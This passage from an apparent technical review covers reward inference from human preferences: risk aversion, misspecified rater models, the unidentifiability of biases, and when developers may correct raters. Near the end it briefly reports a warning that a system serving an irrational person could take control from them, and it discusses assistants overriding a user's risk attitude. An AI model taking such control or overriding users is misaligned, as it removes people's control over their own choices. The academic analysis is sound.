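Apesteguia and Ballester recommend adding the noise to ω, as in the last column, where the probability always falls as risk aversion rises. In their 2015 working paper, they compared the two approaches on choices by 253 people. Estimated risk aversion was 0.66 with noise in the utilities and 0.75 with noise in ω. For the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

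Noise in ω alone can't explain simple slips, though, such as taking $4 over $5, because $5 is better at every level of risk aversion. A learner would have to add a small chance of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did for comparisons of clips.

### An error to correct or a preference to respect?

Suppose a learner has correctly inferred the square-root curve and must choose for the rater between the sure 40 and the even chance of 100. If risk aversion is an error, the learner should use the curve only to interpret the rater's choices, then choose the option with the higher average amount, which is the gamble. If risk aversion is a preference, the learner should also use the curve to make its own choice, and take the 40. The rater's choices fit both views equally well. The section on learning biases from choices covers this problem more generally.

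Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss this dispute for AI agents that act on someone's behalf. On one view, which they illustrate with the philosopher Lara Buchak's work, an attitude to risk is a strategy for getting what a person values. An assistant could then use a different strategy if it worked better. On the other view, people care about risk itself, perhaps because it distresses them or because acting cautiously is part of who they are. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a financial adviser who secretly bets a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. Only on the second view has the client lost something they valued.

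They also set out three policies from the philosopher Johanna Thoma:

- **Deferential.** The assistant adopts the person's own attitude to risk, so a learner has to infer it and plan with it.
- **Required.** The assistant follows an outside standard. The learner still needs to model the rater's attitude to infer the rewards correctly, but then plans with the standard one. This needn't be risk-neutral, since Buchak argues for the most cautious reasonable attitude when the person's own is unknown.
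- **Permissive.** The assistant may use any reasonable attitude, including a compromise between the user's and the developer's.

The case for correcting risk aversion is strongest when a choice is one of many. If the rater faces the same decision 100 times, always taking the gamble pays 5,000 on average, while always taking the sure amount pays 4,000. The gambles pay more in total about 97% of the time. Even the square-root rater should prefer them if utility depends on the total, because their average utility is 70.6, compared with 63.2 for the sure 4,000. Refusing each gamble separately is then a mistake by the rater's own standard. This argument does not justify overriding a rater who faces the choice only once.

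Clatterbuck and colleagues think deference is most plausible when an AI system represents someone, for example by writing their emails and arranging their meetings. They are less sure about systems that people use simply as tools. Deference also has limits when other people are at risk, so a self-driving car shouldn't copy an owner who likes to cut across lanes of traffic.

Deferring to a rater's attitude also requires that attitude to be stable. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that detailed measurements of people's attitudes to risk vary with the method and the context. Loss aversion is especially hard to treat as a preference about outcomes if describing the same final amounts as gains alone reverses the choice.

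A learner could show the rater the same decision in another form, such as the range of likely totals after 100 gambles, and ask again. If the rater switches to the gamble and still chooses it when asked the original question again, the learner has good reason to treat the earlier refusals as errors. If the rater still wants the sure amount after seeing the totals, the case for respecting that choice is much stronger.

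## How far a wrong rater model distorts the reward

No rater model describes a person exactly, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward or a badly wrong one. Three sets of results seem to give different answers. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that an arbitrarily small bias can cause a very large error in the inferred reward, but that under certain conditions the average error stays in proportion to the flaw in the model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that the Boltzmann rule is robust to any error in β but to no error in the discount factor. In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, treating biased people as Boltzmann-rational could be worse than ignoring what they did, while a roughly correct model of the bias often did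 much better.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each group counted as an error.

| | Measure of error | Which rewards and data |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Squared distance between true and learned reward parameters | The true reward, averaged over possible datasets |
| Skalse and Abate | Change in how the reward ranks policies | Worst case over all rewards, with unlimited data |
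| *Human irrationality* | Log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the true reward | Average over simulated people who act for up to 30 steps |

### A tiny bias with a large effect

Hong and colleagues measure the error in a rater model by the KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and those the model predicts. Their negative result applies to continuous actions, such as pressure on an accelerator. For any assumed model and any dataset, they construct a biased person whose divergence from the model is arbitrarily small, yet a maximum-likelihood learner given this dataset infers a reward with more than half the largest possible squared error.

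In a slightly simplified version of their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers have the higher reward when the unknown parameter θ is near 1, and low numbers do when θ is near 0. The person picks 0.99, so a Boltzmann learner infers that θ is near 1. But only when θ is below 0.001, this person overvalues a tiny interval around 0.99 so much that they are about a billion times more likely to pick a number there than the Boltzmann rule predicts. A learner that knew about this bias would infer from the same choice that θ is almost 0.

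The divergence stays small because the interval is narrow. To keep the divergence below 0.01, the person must pick a number from the interval at most about once in 2,000 choices. The theorem therefore concerns data that this person would hardly ever produce, and a bias that lies exactly where the data fell. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely to arise in practice.

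### A bound on the average error

Their positive result assumes strong log-concavity: the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against an unknown reward parameter, must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. One consequence is that once increasing the parameter has made an action less likely, increasing it further can't make the action more likely again.

Let D be the divergence at the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. The expected squared error is then at most 2D/c. With unlimited data, the reason is fairly short:

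1. Maximum likelihood picks the reward whose predictions diverge least from the person's real choices.
2. The true reward's predictions diverge by D, and no divergence is below zero, so the learned reward fits better than the true one by at most D.
3. Under strong log-concavity, a reward at a distance x from the best-fitting one fits worse by at least cx²/2.
4. If x is the distance between the learned and true rewards, then cx²/2 is at most D, and x² is at most 2D/c.

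Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity for both the learner's model and the real person, but this argument requires it only for the learner's model, where a developer can check it. Because the bound is on the squared distance, D has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the limit on the distance.

Suppose a rater with β = 2 compares two options with a gap of 1, and the learner assumes β = 1. The rater picks the better option 88% of the time, so the learner infers a gap of 2, a squared error of 1. The learner's model predicts 73% for the true gap, and the divergence between 88% and 73% is 0.067. At β = 1, the curvature of the log-probability is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. If gaps can't exceed 2, the minimum curvature c is 0.105 and the bound on the squared error is 1.28, not far above the actual error. If gaps can be as large as 5, c falls to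 0.0067 and the bound rises to 20. If gaps have no limit, c is zero and there is no bound. So even the ordinary Boltzmann rule meets the assumption only when rewards have a known limit.

Planning can also break the assumption. In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person in the middle of a small grid can go up, towards one goal worth θ and another worth 10 − θ. If the best alternative is worth 6, going up is the right choice when θ is below 4 or above 6. The plot then has two peaks, and someone who goes up may have a low θ or a high one.

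Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity typically holds. They also object to the assumption that exactly one reward fits the data best. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes the problem as ill-posed, because many rewards can lead to the same behaviour.

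For a person who discounts with γ* and a learner that assumes γ̃, Hong and colleagues prove that D is at most

2·|A|·R·|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R is the size of the largest possible reward. The limit shrinks to zero as γ̃ approaches the true value, but it can be extremely loose. With four actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it is 133. A divergence of 0.067 was already enough to double the inferred gap in the previous example.

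### Gridworlds and a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues tested whether the pattern suggested by the bound holds for natural biases. In three 8-by-4 gridworlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth θ or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The true θ was 3, and the learner chose among 64 values between 1 and 4. Some simulated people were myopic, which made the waypoint too attractive. Others underestimated the risk of a move going astray, which made the goal too attractive. For both biases, the error in θ rose with the divergence, and small divergences led to small errors.

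In the next test, people had to land a simulated spacecraft, and the learner had to infer the horizontal position of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft, and others had not finished training. The results followed the same pattern as before. However, each half-trained pilot had a fixed policy, and real beginners improve as they practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling people's mistakes generally assumes a fixed policy, and studies how to infer rewards from someone who is still learning.

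Hong and colleagues also collected flights from ten people, who used simplified controls. They tended to allow too little for gravity, and often crashed before reaching a pad that was off to one side. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the combined flights and treated it as the true human behaviour. They then gave the learner rater models that mixed a near-optimal pilot with this policy in different proportions. The error in the inferred position shrank as the policy's share of the mix grew, and no small flaw in the model caused a sudden large error.

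These results are encouraging but narrow. The learner only had to find one number, which leaves little room for very different rewards to fit the same behaviour. The test with human data also improved the rater model in the easiest way, by mixing in more of the correct model. If pilots actually misjudge gravity, a developer who adds myopia to the model of them might not make it more accurate.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites Hong and colleagues, along with Skalse and Abate, for the claim that reward inference can be highly brittle, including in continuous control. Hong and colleagues' constructed example with the tiny interval supports that claim, but their continuous-control experiments, which use lunar lander, are evidence against it.

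### Why β is safe and γ is not

Skalse and Abate ask whether the learned reward ranks every policy in the same order as the true one. A wrong β does not change this ranking because it only multiplies the learned reward by a positive number. Their 2023 theorem allows β to depend on what the person wants, so someone can be more careful when the goal matters more to them. But β has to be the same in every state, so the theorem does not cover a person who is more careful in some situations than in others.

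An easier test requires only that the true and learned rewards have the same best policies. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule passes this test for any rater who takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often. A learner that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no misspecification under either test.

The discount factor fails both tests because of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Suppose the person visits states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and discounts with the same γ. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), which cancels the −Φ(s₁) from the second step once that is discounted to −γΦ(s₁). The same happens for every later state. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it doesn't depend on what the person does. Shaping therefore leaves the behaviour unchanged, so Φ can't be inferred from it.

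Now add up the same rewards with a different discount factor, δ. The two terms for s₁ no longer cancel, and leave (γ − δ)Φ(s₁). Over the whole path, the added rewards come to

−Φ(s₀) + (γ − δ)·[Φ(s₁) + δΦ(s₂) + δ²Φ(s₃) + …].

The effect is the same as adding an extra reward of (γ − δ)Φ(s) for each visit to a state s. Because the choices don't limit the size of Φ, this extra reward can outweigh the rest of the reward, however close δ is to γ.

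Skalse and Abate illustrate this with three states, where a person can go straight to the last state or pass through the middle one first. Suppose the direct route is worth 0, the detour gives one reward today and another tomorrow, and the person's γ is 0.9.

| Φ of the middle state | Reward today | Reward tomorrow | Value at 0.9 | Value at 0.91 | Value at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
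| 10 | 10 | −10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 91 | −100 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| 1,000 | 901 | −1,000 | 1 | −9 | −49 |

At β = 1, this person takes the detour 73% of the time in every row. Because the behaviour is the same in all four cases, a learner that assumes 0.95 can't infer from it whether the detour is good or bad when evaluated at 0.95.

Evaluating the inferred reward with the person's own γ doesn't solve the problem. For example, a learner that assumes γ = 0.95 may expect a detour to be worth 1. A reward of 1 today and 0 tomorrow fits that value, but so does −94 today and 100 tomorrow. If the person's γ is 0.9, the first is still worth 1, but the second is worth −4.

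In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, a summary for general readers, Skalse and Abate (2023) call their result about the discount factor γ somewhat surprising, because researchers often choose γ more or less arbitrarily. Their first theorem required policy rankings to match exactly, and they expected a nearly correct γ to give a similar ranking. The 2024 paper tested this with a distance that runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate proved that with any error in γ, however small, a distance below 0.5 is not guaranteed.

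They proved the same for a learner that is wrong about where actions lead. Suppose a person believes that an action succeeds half the time. Rewards of 2 for success and 0 for failure then average 1, as do rewards of −98 for success and 100 for failure. If the action actually succeeds 60% of the time, the averages are 1.2 and −18.8.

### What changes when rewards have limits

A guarantee of this kind fails if even one pair of rewards violates it, however bizarre that pair is. In the last row of the table, for example, a person gains 901 today and loses 1,000 tomorrow from a choice they make only 73% of the time. If we know that every reward lies between −10 and 10, the last two rows are impossible. In the other two rows, the detour is worth at least 0.9 to a planner with a discount factor of 0.91.

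The same reasoning works in general. If no reward is larger than R in size, and two rewards differ only by shaping, then Φ can't be larger than 2R/(1 − γ). The residue over a whole path is therefore at most

2R·|γ − δ| / ((1 − γ)(1 − δ)).

This is the same limit that Hong and colleagues derived for the divergence, apart from the number of actions. The two groups' results on the discount factor are therefore compatible. The possible damage shrinks in proportion to the error in γ when rewards are bounded, but it can be arbitrarily large when they are not. In the gridworld tests, the learner could not add shaping to the reward because θ was the only unknown.

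Even when rewards are bounded, small errors in the discount factor γ can do harm in long tasks. With discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the residue can be 33 times R.

Skalse and Abate discuss restricting the candidate rewards further. For instance, if only a single transition between states can have a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. But a restriction helps only if the true reward is among the remaining candidates, and without much information about the person, there may be no good way to choose the restriction.

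### Worse than ignoring the person

Chan, Critch and Dragan ran their main simulations for *Human irrationality* in 20 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The simulated people had biases such as myopia, optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. The learner calculated the exact posterior from their behaviour, so approximation errors can't explain the results. If all 64 candidates are equally likely at the start, a learner that ignores the behaviour has a log loss of log 64, or 4.16.

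Assuming that people with systematic biases were Boltzmann-rational could give a higher log loss than ignoring their behavior. A learner often did much better if it knew the type of bias but not its strength, or if it confused two forms of myopia, mistaking a short planning horizon for a low discount factor or the reverse. In a gridworld example, a person who looked at most four steps ahead went for a nearby reward because a second one was too far away to notice. A Boltzmann learner would conclude that the distant reward wasn't much better than the near one.

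Some of the damage may have come from overconfidence. The Boltzmann learner always assumed β = 10, which implies that a person choosing between two options whose rewards differ by 1 picks the worse one about once in 22,000 choices. The learner therefore treats each biased choice as overwhelming evidence that the chosen option is better.

The example with two hypotheses, "A is better by 1" and "B is better by 1", helps separate overconfidence from the bias itself. Suppose the learner sees one choice per question, and a bias makes the person choose the worse option on a certain share of questions.

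| Assumed β | Average log loss, worse option on 20% of questions | Average log loss, worse option on 60% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (choices ignored) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 6.00 |

When the bias misleads the person on 20% of questions, their choices are useful, and a learner does worse than the prior only if it sets β too high. At 60%, the learner does worse with any positive β than it would by ignoring the choices, although overconfidence still accounts for most of the loss at β = 10.

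Chan, Critch and Dragan tried only one β for the Boltzmann learner, so their comparison doesn't show which column their simulated people resemble. The answer probably depends on the bias. Fitting β helped with myopia but not with optimism in Ghosal and colleagues' gridworld, and no fixed β worked on the mostly biased labels in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. A fairer version of the 2021 comparison would fit β to each simulated person before measuring how much modeling the bias helps.

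*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites these simulations as empirical confirmation that a wrong behavioural model can lead to large errors. That seems right, but log loss can be high even when the error is harmless under Skalse and Abate's own theorems. This could happen if the learner's only mistake were assuming too high a β for people who followed the Boltzmann rule.

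### The same mistake under different measures

In the earlier example, the rater has β = 2, but the learner assumes β = 1 and infers a gap of 2 instead of 1. The squared error is 1, but the ranking is correct, so Skalse and Abate would count no error. If the learner instead has to decide between our two hypotheses after seeing one choice by the rater, its average log loss is 0.43, compared with 0.37 for a learner that knows the true β.

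The squared error can also be small when the ranking is wrong. Suppose the true gap is 0.01 and the learned gap is −0.01. The squared error is 0.0004, but the ranking is backwards. At β = 1, these gaps correspond to choice probabilities of 50.25% and 49.75%, so a bias of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the ranking. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, under their distance, no rater model whose predictions change smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann rule, can guarantee a good ranking after even a tiny change in the observed behaviour.

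The measure that matters depends on what the learner does next. A planner that uses only the learned reward needs the right ranking, though reversing two nearly equal options does little harm. A system that adds rewards from several sources, or trains a language model under a KL penalty, also needs the right scale. A learner that must decide whether to act or ask another question needs accurate probabilities, so the overconfidence in the 2021 simulations would be a serious fault in that case.

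The result about γ matters less for chatbots, whose training mostly avoids discounting, but a wrong rater model can still reverse a ranking. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with two answers that endorse a user's false belief and two that correct it. Raters prefer one of the endorsements to the first correction 98% of the time, the first correction to the second 94% of the time, and the second correction to that same endorsement 64% of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. The average log-odds favour the endorsements, mostly because of the 98% result, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives the endorsements a lower average reward than the corrections.

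## Whether biases can be learned from the choices themselves

Because a wrong rater model can do so much damage, it would be useful to learn the model from the choices too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without further assumptions, no amount of data lets a learner work out both what people want and how they go wrong.

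*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most of us would conclude that the student underestimated the work, but the behaviour also fits a student who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later, or one who enjoys long nights of writing.

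### One behaviour, many explanations

The argument has four steps.

1. A person's behaviour depends on a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into choices, including the person's foresight, mistakes and biases. The Boltzmann rule with β = 1 is one planner, and naive hyperbolic planning is another.
2. The learner observes only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann let it know exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help.
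3. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour in question.
4. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward at all.

Suppose a rater always picks the longer of two answers. Three explanations fit perfectly:

| Planner | Reward of the longer answer | Reward of the shorter answer |
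|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Picks the longer answer whatever the rewards are | anything | anything |

A chatbot trained on the first reward would write longer answers, and one trained on the second would write shorter ones. The third explanation is consistent with any reward.

In the earlier example with rewards of 50 and 100, the learner could infer both the rater's discount rate and the ratio of the rewards only because it started with the correct assumption that the rater discounted hyperbolically.

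An assistant can't guarantee low regret by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward that fits the human's behaviour makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret.

### Why simplicity does not help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given description. Suppose the shortest program for a person's complete behaviour is 1,000 bits long.

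1. Running the right planner on the right reward produces the behaviour. If the instruction to do so takes 10 bits, no matching pair can be shorter than 990 bits, because it would then give a program for the behaviour shorter than 1,000 bits.
2. The planner that ignores the reward is a copy of the behaviour with a short wrapper around it, and the reward can be zero everywhere. If the wrapper takes 20 bits, this pair takes 1,020 bits, which is within 30 bits of the minimum.
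3. A perfect maximiser also fits, if its reward is 1 for doing whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. This pair is about as short.
4. Turning a pair into its opposite takes two minus signs. A minimiser of −r is therefore about as simple as a maximiser of r.

Pairs that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ greatly in probability. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, so a difference of 30 bits is a factor of about a billion. Simplicity could therefore favour the true pair if it happened to be the shortest. But differences in length this small depend on the programming language, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

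Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, on mostly qualitative evidence, that the true pair is much longer than the useless ones. A true account of someone's biases has to specify how large each error is, which the behaviour doesn't determine. For example, experiments have shown that thinking about the last digits of a social security number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify how much of each price was a mistake. If the true pair took 1,200 bits in the earlier example, the prior would favour the useless pair by a factor of 2 to the power of 180.

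The conjecture seems plausible, but the negative conclusion doesn't depend on it. The minimiser of −r is about as simple as the true pair, however complex that pair is. Measures of simplicity that also count a program's running time don't solve the problem either.

### Assumptions that narrow the field

People do read each other's preferences, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about likely rewards and reasonable behaviour that observation alone can't supply. Shah and colleagues considered three assumptions that a learner could use:

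- **The person plans the same way in similar tasks.** This excludes planners invented to explain a single task. It doesn't exclude the minimiser of −r, which can be just as consistent as the maximiser of r.
- **The person is close to optimal.** This excludes the minimiser.
- **The learner knows the reward in some tasks.** If people collect red tiles when red tiles are worth the most, they are neither minimising the reward nor ignoring it. Calibration tasks for β use the same idea, but here the learner has to estimate the whole planner.

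Another option is to look at how a person decides as well as what they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob and has to call or fold. If she wants his money, she might estimate her chances from the cards, conclude that she will probably win, and call. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing, she might judge from his confidence that he has the better hand, and also call. She calls either way, but if a program computed her decision, its code would show which estimate she used. With a human Alice, someone would first have to work out which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob's confidence.

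### Testing the assumptions in gridworlds

Shah and colleagues tested their assumptions on simulated people in random 14-by-14 gridworlds, each with a reward or penalty on seven squares. They simulated six kinds of people: optimal, naive hyperbolic, sophisticated hyperbolic, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident. The last two misjudged how often their moves would go astray. Each kind was tested with and without Boltzmann noise. The learner received 8,000 demonstrations, each showing what the simulated person would do on every square of a map.

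The planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward and produced action probabilities. Training could adjust the network to fit the behaviour for a given reward, or adjust the reward while the network stayed fixed. This allowed two methods:

- **With known rewards.** The learner trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations whose rewards it knew, then inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000.
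- **Without known rewards.** The learner first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent. It then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the 8,000 demonstrations.

For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate either optimal or Boltzmann-rational agents and kept it fixed while inferring rewards. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that an optimal planner earned by using the inferred rewards.

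| Method | Noise-free people | Noisy people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal choice | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann choice | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, no rewards known, start near optimal | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner, no rewards known, random start | 3% | 3% | 2.6% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but much of that advantage came from detecting noise. A learner that knew only whether a person was noisy, and assumed Boltzmann choice for noisy people and optimal choice for the rest, would average about 86%, almost the same as learning the planner without known rewards. Known rewards did help with bias, raising the result for the two kinds of noisy hyperbolic discounter to about 99%, compared with 74–77% under the Boltzmann assumption.

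Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead one to expect the collapse to 2.6%. The learner with the random start could still predict behaviour. When the demonstrator was optimal, it predicted 72% of the demonstrator's actions in new gridworlds with the same rewards, compared with 64% for the learner that started near optimal. Its planner and reward predicted actions well together, but the reward was useless on its own.

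Approximate planning also reduced performance. For the optimal demonstrator, replacing the network with an exact planning calculation raised the result from 86.9% to 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. However, the exact planner assumed near-optimal behaviour and averaged only 71.9% over all the demonstrators, because it did badly with most of the noisy ones.

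Even so, it averaged 96% for the six kinds of noise-free people, five of which were biased. In these small worlds, a biased person often still ended up at the best square, so a learner could do well without understanding the bias. The experiment was therefore a fairly weak test of whether biases can be learned.

### Learning the reward without a planner

*Supervised Reward Inference* avoids the approximate planner by training a network on examples with known rewards to predict reward directly from behaviour. On the same gridworld benchmark, it matched or beat Shah and colleagues' known-reward method for every kind of demonstrator.

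The method also worked with a simulated robot arm that reached towards a target location but never picked anything up. It used these gestures to infer a reward for carrying an object to the target. A robot trained on that reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward.

The method needs a lot of labelled data. In a harder version, where the demonstrating arm circled the wrong place, the figure was 78% with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task, but only 2% with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task. The new behaviour must also come from the same kind of person doing the same kind of thing as in the training examples. All the demonstrators were again simulated.

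A learner can sometimes detect a bias without knowing the rewards if it limits which rewards it considers. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated a driver who couldn't attend to everything on the road, then fitted a standard model with unlimited attention by adjusting its reward parameters, noise and discount rate. The best fit was much noisier than the simulated driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, since a reward for copying the driver's every move would have fitted perfectly. The paper's limited set of rewards excluded that one, which is an assumption about what drivers want.

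### Models fitted to millions of human choices

Researchers now have much larger records of real decisions. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) fitted a model called CORE to 7,036,442 choices from 137 psychological experiments. CORE takes a transcript of an experiment and outputs the probability that the participant will press each button next. In 47 of 62 studies, it predicted new participants' choices better than Centaur, an earlier model. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes Centaur as a version of the language model Llama 3.1 further trained on data from 160 experiments.

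Binz and Schulz also used CORE to simulate participants, and it reproduced 50 of the 67 effects they tested. Nobody appears to have used either model to infer rewards.

Better prediction alone won't identify the reward, since Armstrong and Mindermann's learner predicts everything perfectly and still can't identify it. But in many experiments, researchers tell participants how they can earn points or money, so the transcripts are a large collection of tasks with roughly known rewards. A learner could write different candidate rewards into the instructions and check which one makes a person's choices most probable under the model. This would apply Shah and colleagues' assumption of known rewards on a much larger scale, and researchers would need to test it on people whose rewards they knew but withheld from the learner.

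CORE's failures suggest where this approach might go wrong. CORE has no explicit planning mechanism and failed to reproduce two of the six planning effects. It did worst on language and social judgment, reproducing 7 of 12 effects, probably because it has no information about the world outside the experiments. People use both skills to compare chatbot answers. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also suggests that Centaur's success may partly reflect hidden regularities in its dataset.

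According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But it belongs to a tradition that assumes people maximise expected reward, so its scale is not evidence that a learner can discover biases.

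### Changing the question to fit the model

A developer can try to get raters to answer the way the model assumes, rather than fit the model to the raters. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with short clips of a vehicle on a grid. The reward is −1 for each move, +1 for a coin and +50 for reaching the goal.

Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal. In one clip, it makes two moves away from the goal and picks up a coin. In the other, it makes two moves towards the goal. Two rater models disagree about which clip people will prefer:

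- **Partial return** adds up the rewards within the clip. The first clip scores −1 and the second −2, so at β = 1 raters should choose the first 73% of the time.
- **Regret** measures how much the vehicle's moves reduce the best total it can still achieve. The first clip has a regret of 3 and the second a regret of 0, so raters should choose the second 95% of the time.

Most methods assume partial return, but people's answers tend to be closer to regret. A learner that assumes partial return could then take a preference for the second clip as a sign that the rater dislikes coins.

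Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to change participants' answers. All participants first learned the rewards, so the researchers could check each answer against the model.

| Change | Participants per group | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Clear shift towards either model |
| Train people to use one of the models | 10 | Clear shift towards either model |
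| Reword the question | 9 | Small shift, significant only for partial return |

The first change isn't practical, because a developer who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward. Training is practical only if it carries over to new tasks. When people moved to a different game, training in partial return still affected their answers, but training in regret had no measurable effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out.

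Rewording the question is the easiest option. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and for regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with chance events, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage a third model, based on expected outcomes. The only significant shift was an unintended one towards regret.

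Getting people to follow the model doesn't guarantee a better reward either. Training people in partial return made their answers fit that model much better, but the learned rewards led to good behaviour less often than those learned from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a problem with identifying rewards from partial returns. The rewordings did improve the learned rewards in the game without chance events, but each group had only nine people, so this result is merely suggestive.

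These experiments changed which quantity people judged but did not address risk aversion or other kinds of irrationality. Most chatbot training also treats an answer as a single step, where the difference between the models largely disappears. The general approach could still help with other biases. For instance, hindsight ratings, which shoppers gave the chatbot after seeing the outcome, reduced the effect of false predictions.

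When people bring their own preferences, though, a developer can't easily tell whether a new question has removed an error or asked about something else. Someone who names the path with better immediate outcomes may still prefer the other one. People may also answer strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators overrode their own judgments when they believed their answers would shape a learning system.

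### When is it legitimate to correct a rater?

Every correction relies on an assumption about what the rater really wants, and someone has to choose that assumption. The choice matters more as the system becomes more powerful. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system trying to serve an irrational person's preferences could have reason to take control away from that person.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that the right to overrule raters depends on why the developer asked them. Under the extension model, raters try to answer as the designers would. Under the evidence model, they provide information about facts or about a community's views. Under the authority model, they represent the public and have some right to decide. The table gives Coyne's examples.

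| Role of the raters | Example | When designers disagree with them | When raters disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Designers can overrule them | Treat it as noise |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | Designers need better evidence | Usually a sign of error |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | The designers' own view is beside the point | Part of what the developer is measuring |
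| Authority | Should a chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Raters' decisions bind the designers to some degree | Settle it by a fair procedure |

Giving each rater a separate β can therefore be reasonable in one project and wrong in another. It makes sense for medication doses, where careful raters provide better evidence. But it also gives a choice by a rater with β = 2 four times the weight of a choice by a rater with β = 0.5. If the raters are there to represent the public, that amounts to giving some people four times as many votes, and a negative β would count a dissenter's vote for the option they rejected.

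Screening raters raises the same issue. Coyne reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT project selected raters partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a soft threshold of 75%. This screening suited the project's stated aim of following the researchers' own preferences, but in a project meant to measure community standards, it would remove some of the relevant views. Coyne also warns against claiming that the public or independent experts made a decision when the designers kept control, because this makes the designers seem less responsible for any harm.

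Reward inference, as defined here, aims at what is good by the rater's own standards. Of Coyne's three models, this is closest to evidence about people's views, with the rater as a community of one. On this reading, a designer may correct a mistake that the rater would recognise as one, but not a taste that the designer merely finds odd. Where raters have authority over a decision, they should arguably also decide which biases to correct. Coyne makes a similar point about conflicts between values, which developers could also settle using any of the three models.

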